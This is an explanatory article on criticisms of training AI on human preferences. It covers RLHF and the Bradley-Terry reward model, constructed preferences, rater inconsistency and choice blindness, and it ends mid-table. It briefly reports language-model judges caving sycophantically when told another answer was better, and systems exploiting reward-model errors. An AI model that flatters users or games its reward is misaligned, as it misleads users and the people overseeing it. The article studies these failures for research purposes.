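# Why training AI on human preferences has been criticised: evidence from psychology, decision theory, training practice and social epistemology

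## How AI systems are trained on human preferences

Preference-based alignment is the practice of training or designing an AI system to satisfy human preferences, which developers usually learn by asking people to compare two of the system's outputs. It is part of AI alignment, the wider project of making AI systems act reliably in line with human values or intentions. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which came to public attention with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. Critics have drawn on psychology, decision theory, social epistemology (the study of how people form knowledge together) and experience with training. Some argue that people often have no settled preference to report, or that no single score can represent what they value. Others point to problems at later stages, where systems learn to exploit errors in the score, raters reward answers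 that agree with them, and a deployed system changes the people who judge it.

### From two answers to a reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Researchers call this distribution a policy, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shifts it towards responses that people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for a set of models called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample prompts, and trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave between six and 36 pairwise choices per ranking.

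The team used these choices to train a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Finally, the reward model scored new responses to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. The human judgments therefore affect the final system only through the reward model.

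To get numbers out of choices, developers need a rule that connects the two. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the probability of choosing response A over response B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the reward of A. Equal rewards give a 50% probability that a rater chooses A. If 70% of raters choose A, the formula implies a reward difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A difference of 2 corresponds to 88% and a difference of 3 to 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate how often one will beat the other.

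The reward model is trained to assign rewards that make the raters' recorded choices probable. For each comparison, the training loss is −log of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. If the rater picked A and the reward model puts A ahead by 0.85, the formula gives A a probability of about 70%, and the loss is about 0.36. If the model instead puts B ahead by 0.85, the loss is about 1.2, and training pushes the two rewards back towards the rater's order. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, so the data for those pairs cannot show a 70% split. The reward model has to estimate such splits from many similar pairs.

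The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any predicted choice. A high reward therefore means only that people are likely to choose a response over the alternatives, which may all be bad. The size of a difference reflects how consistently people choose one response over another, which may not match how much better they think it is. A small advantage that every rater notices produces a larger difference than a big one that raters disagree about. The formula also implies that the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the difference grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this was unrealistic and assumed instead that a rater answers at random 10% of the time.

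The InstructGPT team tested how well reward models predict raters' choices by dividing its raters into five groups and training each model on data from four of them. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of the choices of raters in the group left out. Raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a rater's choices about as well as another rater would have.

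### Training against the reward

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the policy that maximises average reward puts all its probability on the single top-scoring text, or on the few texts that tie for first place. This would happen even with a perfect reward, since the objective gives no credit for variety. Maximising a learned reward is also risky because the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was fitted on.

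Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, the distribution of responses the model gives before training on the reward. The penalty uses the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler), a measure of how far the trained policy has moved: take the logarithm of the ratio between the trained probability and the base probability of a response, and average it over the responses the trained policy gives. The objective is then to maximise

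average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained policy, base policy)

The number β is the optimisation pressure. The larger β is, the smaller the penalty for departing from the base policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use β this way in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, but several older papers use it for the inverse, the coefficient in front of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best policy gives each response y the probability

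base probability of y × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Training on the reward, in this idealised form, reweights what the model could already produce. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating: the base policy is the prior, the exponential term plays the part of evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior. A response with zero probability under the base policy stays at zero however high its reward.

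The example of the 70% majority shows how strong the reweighting can be. Suppose the base policy gives only A and B, equally often. With β = 1, the reward difference of 0.85 multiplies the odds of A by 7/3, so the trained policy gives A 70% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred it. With β = 5, it multiplies the odds by (7/3)⁵, about 69, so the policy gives A 98.6% of the time and B only 1.4%, although 30% of raters preferred B. Real training only approximates this solution, but Shapira and colleagues note that the standard algorithms come close when they run near convergence on a sufficiently flexible network.

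A simpler way to use a reward model is Best-of-N, which doesn't change the policy. The developer draws N responses from the base policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward. Like β, N controls how far the results move from the base policy. If no two responses tie, the kept response beats a single fresh draw with probability N/(N+1), because each of the N+1 draws is equally likely to score highest. This probability is 80% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 16. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives this result and a formula for the distance from the base policy, log N − (N−1)/N, which is about 0.64 for N = 4 and 1.84 for N = 16. At a given distance, no policy can have a win rate more than one percentage point higher. However, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) constructs a case in which the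 gap between the distance formula and the true KL divergence has no limit.

### Two related methods

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that developers can skip the separate reward model. They started from the exact solution above and turned it round. If the trained policy equals the base policy times exp(β × r), then the reward of a response must equal

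(1/β) × log(trained probability / base probability)

plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, so that term cancels. What remains is an expression for the rater's choice in terms of the policy alone, and one can fit the language model to the comparisons directly, with no reinforcement learning. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method did as well as RLHF or better. It keeps the Bradley-Terry model and the same underlying objective, however, so an objection to either of those applies to direct preference optimisation too.

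Inverse reinforcement learning is an older, related method in which a system observes a person's actions and looks for the reward function that would make them sensible, without asking the person to compare anything. Since people make mistakes, researchers usually assume the Boltzmann choice model, in which the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to exp(λ × U(c)), where U(c) is the utility the person can expect from c. The parameter λ represents how reliably the person picks the better option. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches perfect optimisation. With two options, the Boltzmann model becomes the Bradley-Terry model, with λ × U as the reward, so clicking on the better of two answers can also be treated as behaviour from which to infer a utility function.

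### Why developers adopted the approach

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described how hard it is to write a reward for a task such as training a robot to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be defined in terms of the robot's sensors, and a simple formula is likely to reward behaviour that nobody wanted. Inverse reinforcement learning can avoid this problem if a person can demonstrate the task. People cannot easily demonstrate how a machine with many joints and a nonhuman body should move, but they can still recognise the right behaviour.

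The team had non-expert contractors compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, from simulated robots and Atari games. They took three to five seconds on average to answer, and in some settings they found comparing clips easier than scoring them. The system learned most of the tasks from between half an hour and five hours of human time, with feedback on less than 1% of its behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences (2019)* applied the method to language models and used a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point.

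Specifying what a model should do is even harder for language, since nobody has a formula for a clear explanation or a tactful reply. Lambert, in the introductory textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference data as a proxy that developers use because they cannot write a precise loss function for what people want from a model. Training on this proxy worked well, as judged by the developers' own raters. Ouyang and colleagues reported that contractors preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

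The method also has moral appeal because it appears to respect people's own judgment. Engineers do not have to define a good answer in advance. In practice, this deference is limited. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the labelling instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room, and they stated that they had aligned the model to a particular group's preferences rather than to human values in general.

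### Preference data in 2025 and 2026

Comparisons are now one training signal among several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes how the company updated the models in ChatGPT, first with supervised training on good responses and then with reinforcement learning. The rewards depended on measures such as whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave), and whether users liked them. An update in April 2025 added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says the relative weighting of these signals shapes the models' behaviour, but the post does not give the weights.

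According to Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, which refers to events of 2026, developers can reward correctness where a program can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem or a piece of code with tests. They use preferences where there is no right answer, for instance to decide which of two poems is better. The two methods overlap, because developers also generate preference pairs automatically. For example, they count a correct solution as preferred to an incorrect one, or a response that follows a formatting instruction as preferred to one that ignores it. Companies collect human choices from paid annotators and from ordinary users, who may see two responses side by side.

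Shapira and colleagues (2026) still treat the Bradley-Terry fit and the KL-penalised objective as the standard formal description of preference training. Criticism of that description applies to a current system to the extent that preferences shaped it, which outsiders can seldom determine. Lambert observes that companies keep their training private, so outsiders cannot check whether a finished model reflects even the instructions the annotators received.

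### The theory behind it, and what it assumes

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that these methods share a philosophical outlook, which they call preferentism, a word they take from the philosophy of welfare. In brief, it is the view that preferences adequately represent human values and are the right target for alignment. They divide it into four theses:

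1. Rational choice theory describes people well. Human behaviour comes close to maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
2. Expected utility theory is the standard of rationality. A rational agent maximises its average utility, weighted by the probability of each outcome, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by this standard.
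3. Aligning a system with one person means making it act so as to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. Aligning a system with many people means making it act so as to satisfy their preferences in aggregate.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present these four theses as a cluster of views and say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. A developer can use RLHF as a convenient tool without believing any thesis about human values. This distinction matters because some criticisms attack the theses, while others would apply to RLHF even if all four were true.

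Fitting a reward model treats each recorded choice as a noisy measurement of an underlying reward, which assumes that people have a preference before they are asked about it. Psychological research suggests that people often construct preferences while answering. Fitting the model also assumes that the question captures the preference, but an InstructGPT contractor was usually judging replies to a stranger's prompt and could not see why the stranger wanted the reply.

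The reward model returns a single number, so a single number must be able to represent what the rater prefers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that this is possible for preferences that satisfy certain axioms. One of these is completeness, which requires that a person can rank any two options or call them equal. Lambert describes this theorem as the usual justification for a scalar reward, but thinks that human preferences meet essentially none of its conditions. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors answer that they could not compare two clips, but left those answers out of the data.

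Training one reward model on all raters' choices assumes that their answers can be pooled. When two raters disagree, the Bradley-Terry formula models the disagreement as random variation around a common reward and cannot represent a difference in their standards.

The remaining assumption is that preferences stay the same while developers optimise the system. The exact solution above holds r fixed and changes only the policy. Developers then release that policy, and users' reactions to it can become training data for the next round. If using the system has changed what they prefer, the next reward model will be fitted to preferences that the last one helped to produce.

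## Preferences formed while the rater is answering

Since the 1960s, psychologists and political scientists have used questions about gambles, public health programmes and politics to test whether people already hold a preference when asked for it. They found that people often put a ranking together while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind, rather than recalling one from memory, and that a different question about the same options can produce a different ranking. Psychologists call a preference formed this way a constructed preference. This raises a problem of measurement validity for AI training, because a recorded answer may not measure what developers take it to measure.

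### Choosing, pricing and wording

A person who values one gamble more than another should choose it over the other and also ask a higher price for it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of gambles for which they expected people's choices and prices to conflict. In one pair, the first gamble gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The second gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost the same ($3.95 and $3.94), but the first is safer and the second offers a larger prize.

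The first experiment had 173 male undergraduates, who received a fee and did not actually gamble. From each pair they picked the gamble they would rather play, and marked how strongly they preferred it. After about an hour of other work they saw the gambles again, one at a time, and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one. Across the six pairs in the main analysis, their answers fell into these combinations:

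| | Higher price for the safe gamble | Higher price for the large-prize gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe gamble | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the large-prize gamble | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students chose the safe gamble about half the time, but in most of those cases they then put a higher price on the other gamble. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safe gamble. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students (83%) never made it. Carelessness should have produced more reversals in both directions. Indifference is also an unlikely explanation, because students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

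Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people use the information differently in the two tasks. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the prize and adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss. A choice between two gambles has no such starting point. When naming prices, people tended to adjust too little, and asked on average $3.56 more for the large-prize gambles than those gambles were worth. When another group of students named buying prices, the overpricing disappeared and the reversals became less lopsided, with 27.1% of answers in the predicted direction and 12.7% in the other.

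A third experiment gave 14 students real winnings and detailed instructions. They answered each question three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and still reversed in the predicted direction in 32.1% of cases and in the opposite direction in 4.8%. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, the same researchers report reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

AI developers also collect preferences in more than one way. Some raters compare two responses, while chatbot users may give a thumbs-up to a single one. The gambling results are a reason to check whether both methods rank responses the same way. They don't show how often the rankings would differ, since a gamble's dollar payoff influences the price people put on it, and a written response has no such payoff.

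Wording can have a similar effect when the task stays the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that the wording changes the point from which people judge the outcomes. Lives saved look like gains, which people prefer to secure, while deaths look like losses, which they take risks to avoid.

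Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward for the certain programme is 0.94 higher than for the risky one when fitted to the first group's answers, and 1.27 lower when fitted to the second group's. If a developer pooled the two groups, about 47% of people would have chosen the certain programme, and the fitted rewards would be almost equal, even though most of the first group chose the certain programme and most of the second chose the risky one.

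### Answers with no opinion behind them

The people in these experiments were at least weighing something. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse described a more extreme case. He compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found that, on several issues, the correlation was low. In *Position*, a 2026 position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues take this to mean that many respondents had no stable attitude for the survey to measure. People give such answers, which researchers call non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers shifts sharply when a survey adds an "I don't know" option.

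In a 1995 article, *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic made the broader claim that people build preferences from the considerations that seem relevant at the time, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have. A constructed preference can still carry information. For example, a rater who sees a chatbot decline to discuss a controversial person might notice the caution and approve one day, then notice the evasion and disapprove on another. Repeated answers would reveal how much weight the rater gives to each consideration, but they would reveal nothing if the rater had no view at all.

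Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers have spent years improving how they combine annotations without checking whether the annotations are preferences. They distinguish four types of response: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artefacts (where the rater misreads the task or the question is flawed) and genuine preferences. Under their proposal, developers would discard or downweight non-attitudes, ask better questions where preferences are constructed, fix the task where it produces artefacts, and train on genuine preferences.

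One proposal for telling the types apart is to ask raters equivalent questions more than once. A rater can score the same response on two occasions, score two wordings of the same request, or compare the same two responses in both orders. Another test is whether a rater takes a consistent position across different items that involve the same value. Different scores on the two occasions suggest a non-attitude, different scores for the two wordings suggest a constructed preference, and a choice that changes with the order of presentation suggests that the rater is putting in little effort.

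Repeating questions cannot detect every problem. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each can answer consistently even though they are judging different qualities. To detect this difference, developers would have to interview raters or compare how groups respond to the same items.

### How consistent raters are in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two tests to existing data. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. The team looked for nearly identical prompts on which one person had given scores at least 15 points apart, and found 136 such pairs among 683, or 20%. In a much larger pool of pairs the figure was 55%. Different replies to the same prompt can deserve different scores, however. When the team required the prompt, the reply and the model to be the same, 44 inconsistent cases remained. They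 sorted these by hand:

| Type of response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" received 10, 50 and 100 from one person |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's question received 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement received 63 and 85 |

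The coder classified all 18 cases that involved greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. This follows largely from the method, because the coder asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, and answered no for a greeting. A careless movement of the slider could also produce some of these scores. All 44 cases were selected because they were inconsistent, so the 57% can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

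The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful a prompt is. Three pairs of prompts were judged to make the same request in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In four other pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly worse, but 7.9% of the ratings put the milder prompt more than 15 points higher. Seven pairs are a small sample, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse.

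Both datasets consist of scores, while most preference training uses comparisons. A person may score a response 87 one day and 54 another because they use the scale differently, yet still choose it over the same alternative both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes a more direct task than rating in the abstract. They explain that the more widely used training datasets rarely include repeat judgments of the same output by the same person, which the test requires.

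They also found that the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half, so leaving out inconsistent raters would raise the average score. For this comparison they used a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected in a random set of prompts scored by the same person.

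The 13.2 points is the gap between the mean ratings of the two halves, although the paper's abstract describes it as the shift in mean ratings from filtering out inconsistent raters. If each half supplied the same number of ratings, removing one would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points. The paper also reports that, in simulated panels of five raters, filtering reverses the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11.

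These differences are large enough to matter, but it is not clear that the filter removes bad answers. Requests within a theme vary widely in seriousness. Someone who gives 20 to a mild request about privacy and 90 to a dangerous one will show more variation than someone who gives both 90, and will count as less consistent for telling them apart. Dropping such raters would also remove people who take a more permissive view of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers could not screen for inconsistency at recruitment. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

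### Raters who do not notice a swapped choice

Researchers have separately studied how firmly people hold on to a choice they have just made. In a well-known 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped some of the chosen photographs before asking for reasons. The participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and often gave detailed reasons for choices they had never made, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

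In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with AI responses. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic. After half of the choices, they saw a new page with one response, labelled as the one they had selected, and were asked why it was better. For each participant, four of these pages showed the response they had rejected. Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 pointed out none.

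In 21.0% of the swapped trials, people gave written reasons for preferring the response they had rejected, citing details found only in that response. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. In 34.5% of trials, the reasons matched the response the person had originally chosen, even though the page displayed the other one. In another 35.5%, the reasons were too vague to trace to either response, such as "Good response. I like it."

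The experiment shows that many people are only weakly committed to a choice between two unfamiliar texts, and will defend the opposite choice when told it was theirs. This finding needs some qualification, because the page never showed both responses together and participants had little reason to suspect the website. Forty per cent of them showed some awareness of the swaps, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed a swap without saying so at the time. Nor does the experiment show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, since each original choice was recorded before the swap.

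To find out how many labels are unstable, a researcher would have to give the same person the same comparison twice without interfering, which Wu lists as future work. The study found that participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Those labels came from other people, however, so the disagreement could reflect different standards as well as unstable answers. Earlier studies of choice blindness provide some evidence that swapping people's choices without their noticing has lasting effects. In one, manipulated choices between faces influenced what people chose later, and in another, swapped answers to political questions changed how people intended to vote.

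Developers can also use language models as judges. Wu had fifteen models choose between two responses and explain why, then told each one that it had chosen the other response. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. The models could reread their earlier explanation, which made some of them much less likely to accept the false statement. When the first answer contained only a letter, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still rejected nearly every false statement.

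Most models gave in when the experimenter described their choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider. The median acceptance rate in this condition was 91.4%. The models were being sycophantic, not losing track of which response they had chosen. All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

### Which errors average out

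Preference data can reasonably be defended against these criticisms. Many comparisons involve a clear difference in quality, and people will probably answer those the same way twice. In PluriHarms, 89% of raters gave similar scores to two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Where answers vary, the variation can be informative. If a rater chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can treat this as a weak preference for A. The Bradley-Terry formula does this by giving A a reward 1.10 higher than B. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be defensible.

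The defence works best when errors are random. Suppose that p is the share of people who prefer A, and that a share s of all labels is flipped by chance. The recorded share preferring A is then

p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × s

With p = 75% and s = 20%, the recorded share is 65%. The reward difference falls from 1.10 to 0.62, but A stays ahead as long as s is below 50%. With enough labels, a developer can still recover the order despite these random errors.

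Wu tested this by training reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly flipping between 0% and 50% of the 160,800 training labels. The average reward difference between the preferred and the rejected response halved at a flip rate of 16.3% for a model with 86 million parameters, and at 32.6% for one with 2 billion. A rater who answers at random still gives the original label half the time, so these flip rates correspond to about one third and two thirds of raters answering at random. The smaller model's accuracy in predicting human choices fell much less, by 0.9 percentage points at a 10% flip rate and 4.5 points at 30%. Accuracy fell less because it depends only on which response gets the higher reward, not on the size of the difference. Wu warns that developers who check only accuracy would miss the damage.

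The flawed reward models also chose worse responses. Wu used Best-of-N on 200 prompts, with up to 64 responses to each, and scored the winners with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. The improvement over a single random response shrank as the flip rate rose, and vanished at 50%, where the labels contain no information about what people preferred. At every flip rate, the model that chose the winners still gave them higher scores as N increased. Such a rise is no evidence that the responses are improving, because the highest of 64 scores is always at least as high as the highest of the first four.

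Errors concentrated on particular comparisons do more harm than random errors. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward differences, the smaller model disagreed with its counterpart trained on unflipped data on 40% of test pairs. Flipping a random 30% produced disagreement on about 20%. Wu considers the first pattern more realistic because people are probably least reliable on close comparisons. But the test is severe because it reversed every one of these close comparisons, while an unsure rater would get some right by luck.

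More data cannot remove an error that pushes many raters in the same direction. Suppose people are evenly split between two responses. With 1,000 independent labels, chance typically moves the recorded share choosing the first response about 1.6 percentage points away from 50%, and with 100,000 labels about 0.16 points. If the wording of the instructions makes everyone three percentage points more likely to choose the first response, the recorded share approaches 53% as more people answer. Asking a million people about the disease in terms of lives saved would likewise only estimate the 72% more precisely.

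PluriHarms contains an example of each kind of error. In one, 22.2% of raters gave two versions of a question about finding security flaws in software scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages differed by only 1.1 points because the individual differences cancelled out. For the two reactor prompts, a similar share of raters (24.2%) gave scores that far apart, but the averages differed by 14.9 points. A developer who used only one version of the reactor prompt would get a stable average with no sign that it depended on the wording.

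Shared working conditions could have the same effect as shared wording. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under sustained strain, for instance from reading about abuse or suicide, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, a change it calls a rater state shift. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in that state, and the state raises their probability of choosing the comforting response by δ, the share of labels favouring that response rises by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%.

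That result corresponds to a reward difference of 0.12, and training can enlarge its effect. If the base policy gives both responses equally often, the trained policy gives the comforting one 53% of the time with an optimisation pressure of β = 1 and about 65% of the time with β = 5.

Raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same distressing material may also make similar errors. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Their labels are then only as precise as those of about 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average shift, but makes it harder to measure. Developers often treat high agreement between raters as a sign of quality, but it would not reveal the shift.

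These figures are all hypothetical. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no data on preference raters, and the evidence of strain that they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. They do describe what an audit should look for. If they are right, a rater's choices should drift over a session or after exposure to distressing prompts, even after the auditor accounts for changes in topic, instructions and model version. Stable choices under those controls would count against the hypothesis. The most direct test needs records of what each rater saw and when, which only the companies have.

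A more elaborate statistical model could correct for such effects, for example by giving each rater or each wording its own parameter. It would need data in which the raters or wordings vary, which a dataset with one label per comparison and one set of instructions does not provide. Some of the missing data would be cheap to collect. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. Repeats would identify raters who answer at random. To measure the effect of wording, developers would also have to ask the same question in different words.

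## The reasons behind a choice and what a comparison leaves out

Even when a rater gives the same answer however the question is worded, the recorded choice doesn't show why the rater made it. Some philosophers and AI researchers think this missing reason is a bigger problem than inconsistency. In their view, people prefer one thing to another for reasons, such as its honesty or usefulness, so someone who knows only the preference may not be able to predict what the person would want in a new situation.

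### Thin and thick concepts

Philosophers often divide evaluative concepts into thin and thick ones. Thin concepts, such as good, bad, right and wrong, evaluate something while describing very little about it. Thick concepts, such as kind, cruel, courageous and selfish, evaluate something and also describe it substantially, as Vayrynen (2016) explains in *Thick Ethical Concepts*. Someone who calls a remark cruel condemns it and gives some idea of what was wrong with it.

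Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preference is a thin concept. Formally, a preference only orders two options. It can represent a tendency to choose one of them, a liking for it, or a considered judgment in its favour, but it never includes what makes that option better. Citing the philosopher Joseph Raz, they start instead from the idea that rational agents take themselves to act for reasons. These reasons can be desires, such as wanting to avoid pain; intentions, such as a commitment to a career; or evaluative judgments, for which they cite the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. For example, a person may watch a film because they judge it artistic enough to be worth seeing. Most of these judgments use thick concepts, such as helpfulness and honesty. A rater who wants a chatbot to be helpful and honest must have some idea of what those qualities are, but a ranking of two responses does not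 contain that idea.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of the reasons a ranking leaves out. A person who puts their career before their relationships makes the same observable choices whether the motive is ambition or pressure from others. Two groups may rank free speech and content moderation in opposite orders, one because it thinks open debate helps people find the truth, the other because it thinks harmful speech threatens people's dignity. The groups could argue about those reasons and perhaps change their minds, but if we see only their rankings, their disagreement looks like a difference in taste.

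Alignment researchers have often used preferences without discussing what lies behind them. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024, selected from 576 that cite four influential works. Most of these papers did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Edelman and colleagues note that researchers have more recently begun to write values down in ordinary language, for example in published specifications of how a model should behave.

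### How reasons determine a preference

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, developed a formal model of the claim that preferences depend on reasons. It starts with the properties of the options, such as whether a cake is sweet or healthy. At any time, a person focuses on some of these properties, and this set, M, is the person's motivational state. The person also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. The person prefers option x to option y in state M exactly when

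the properties in M that x has rank above the properties in M that y has

Suppose someone ranks a sweet and healthy cake first, then one that is only healthy, then one that is only sweet, then one that is neither. They prefer the healthy cake to the sweet one when they consider both properties, but prefer the sweet one when they think only about sweetness. They have learned nothing new about the cakes, and their weighing relation hasn't changed. In a more realistic example from the paper, a person who has had gallstones starts choosing food for its healthiness and stops caring whether it tastes rich.

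Standard rational choice theory instead assumes that people have fixed preferences over fully described outcomes and change their choices only when they learn something about which outcome will follow. Dietrich and List think this explains some cases but not all. A person who learns in this way must already have given some probability to every relevant possibility, so the theory cannot describe someone who discovers a possibility they had never thought of. It also rules out people who make a plan and later abandon it because their preferences have changed.

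The model rests on two assumptions, which Dietrich and List (2013) discuss in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*. The first is that a person is indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. The second is that a preference between two options doesn't change when the person starts to care about something that neither option has. The paper considers an apparent counterexample to the second assumption, in which a man stops preferring McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant when he becomes interested in wine, which neither sells. Dietrich and List reply that he must also have started to care about sophisticated food, which one of the restaurants offers.

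A critic could object that this kind of reply makes the theory impossible to refute, because one can always suggest another property. But the model makes testable predictions when a researcher adds a hypothesis about which properties can matter, or in what circumstances. For example, if at most three properties can matter at once, a person can sort options into no more than eight levels of preference.

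This model suggests how a constructed preference can have a stable basis. According to Dietrich and List, the framing of a question is one thing that can change which properties a person focuses on. So a rater whose answer depends on the wording may weigh considerations the same way each time but have different ones in mind.

### Two raters who choose the same answer

Two hypothetical raters judge answers to medical questions. One cares only about accuracy and the other only about a reassuring tone. A user asks about a twitching eyelid. Response A explains that this is usually harmless and goes away by itself. Response B wrongly claims that it probably means a serious nerve disease. Both raters choose A, so their labels are identical.

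The next user has noticed blood in their urine, without any pain, and it has since gone away. This time the accurate response is alarming. It says that the symptom can be a sign of cancer and that the user should see a doctor soon. The other response says it is nothing to worry about. The first rater chooses the accurate response and the second chooses the reassuring one, which no one could have predicted from their earlier labels.

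The same problem arises in fitting a reward. Suppose that an accurate response gets a points, a reassuring response gets b points, and a response that is both gets a + b. Response A to the eyelid question is both accurate and reassuring, and response B is neither, so their rewards differ by a + b. If 88% of raters choose A, the Bradley-Terry formula puts this difference at 2. Many pairs of weights add up to 2, and they make very different predictions about the second question:

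| Weight on accuracy (a) | Weight on reassurance (b) | Predicted share choosing the accurate eyelid answer | Predicted share choosing the accurate urine answer |
|---|---|---|---|
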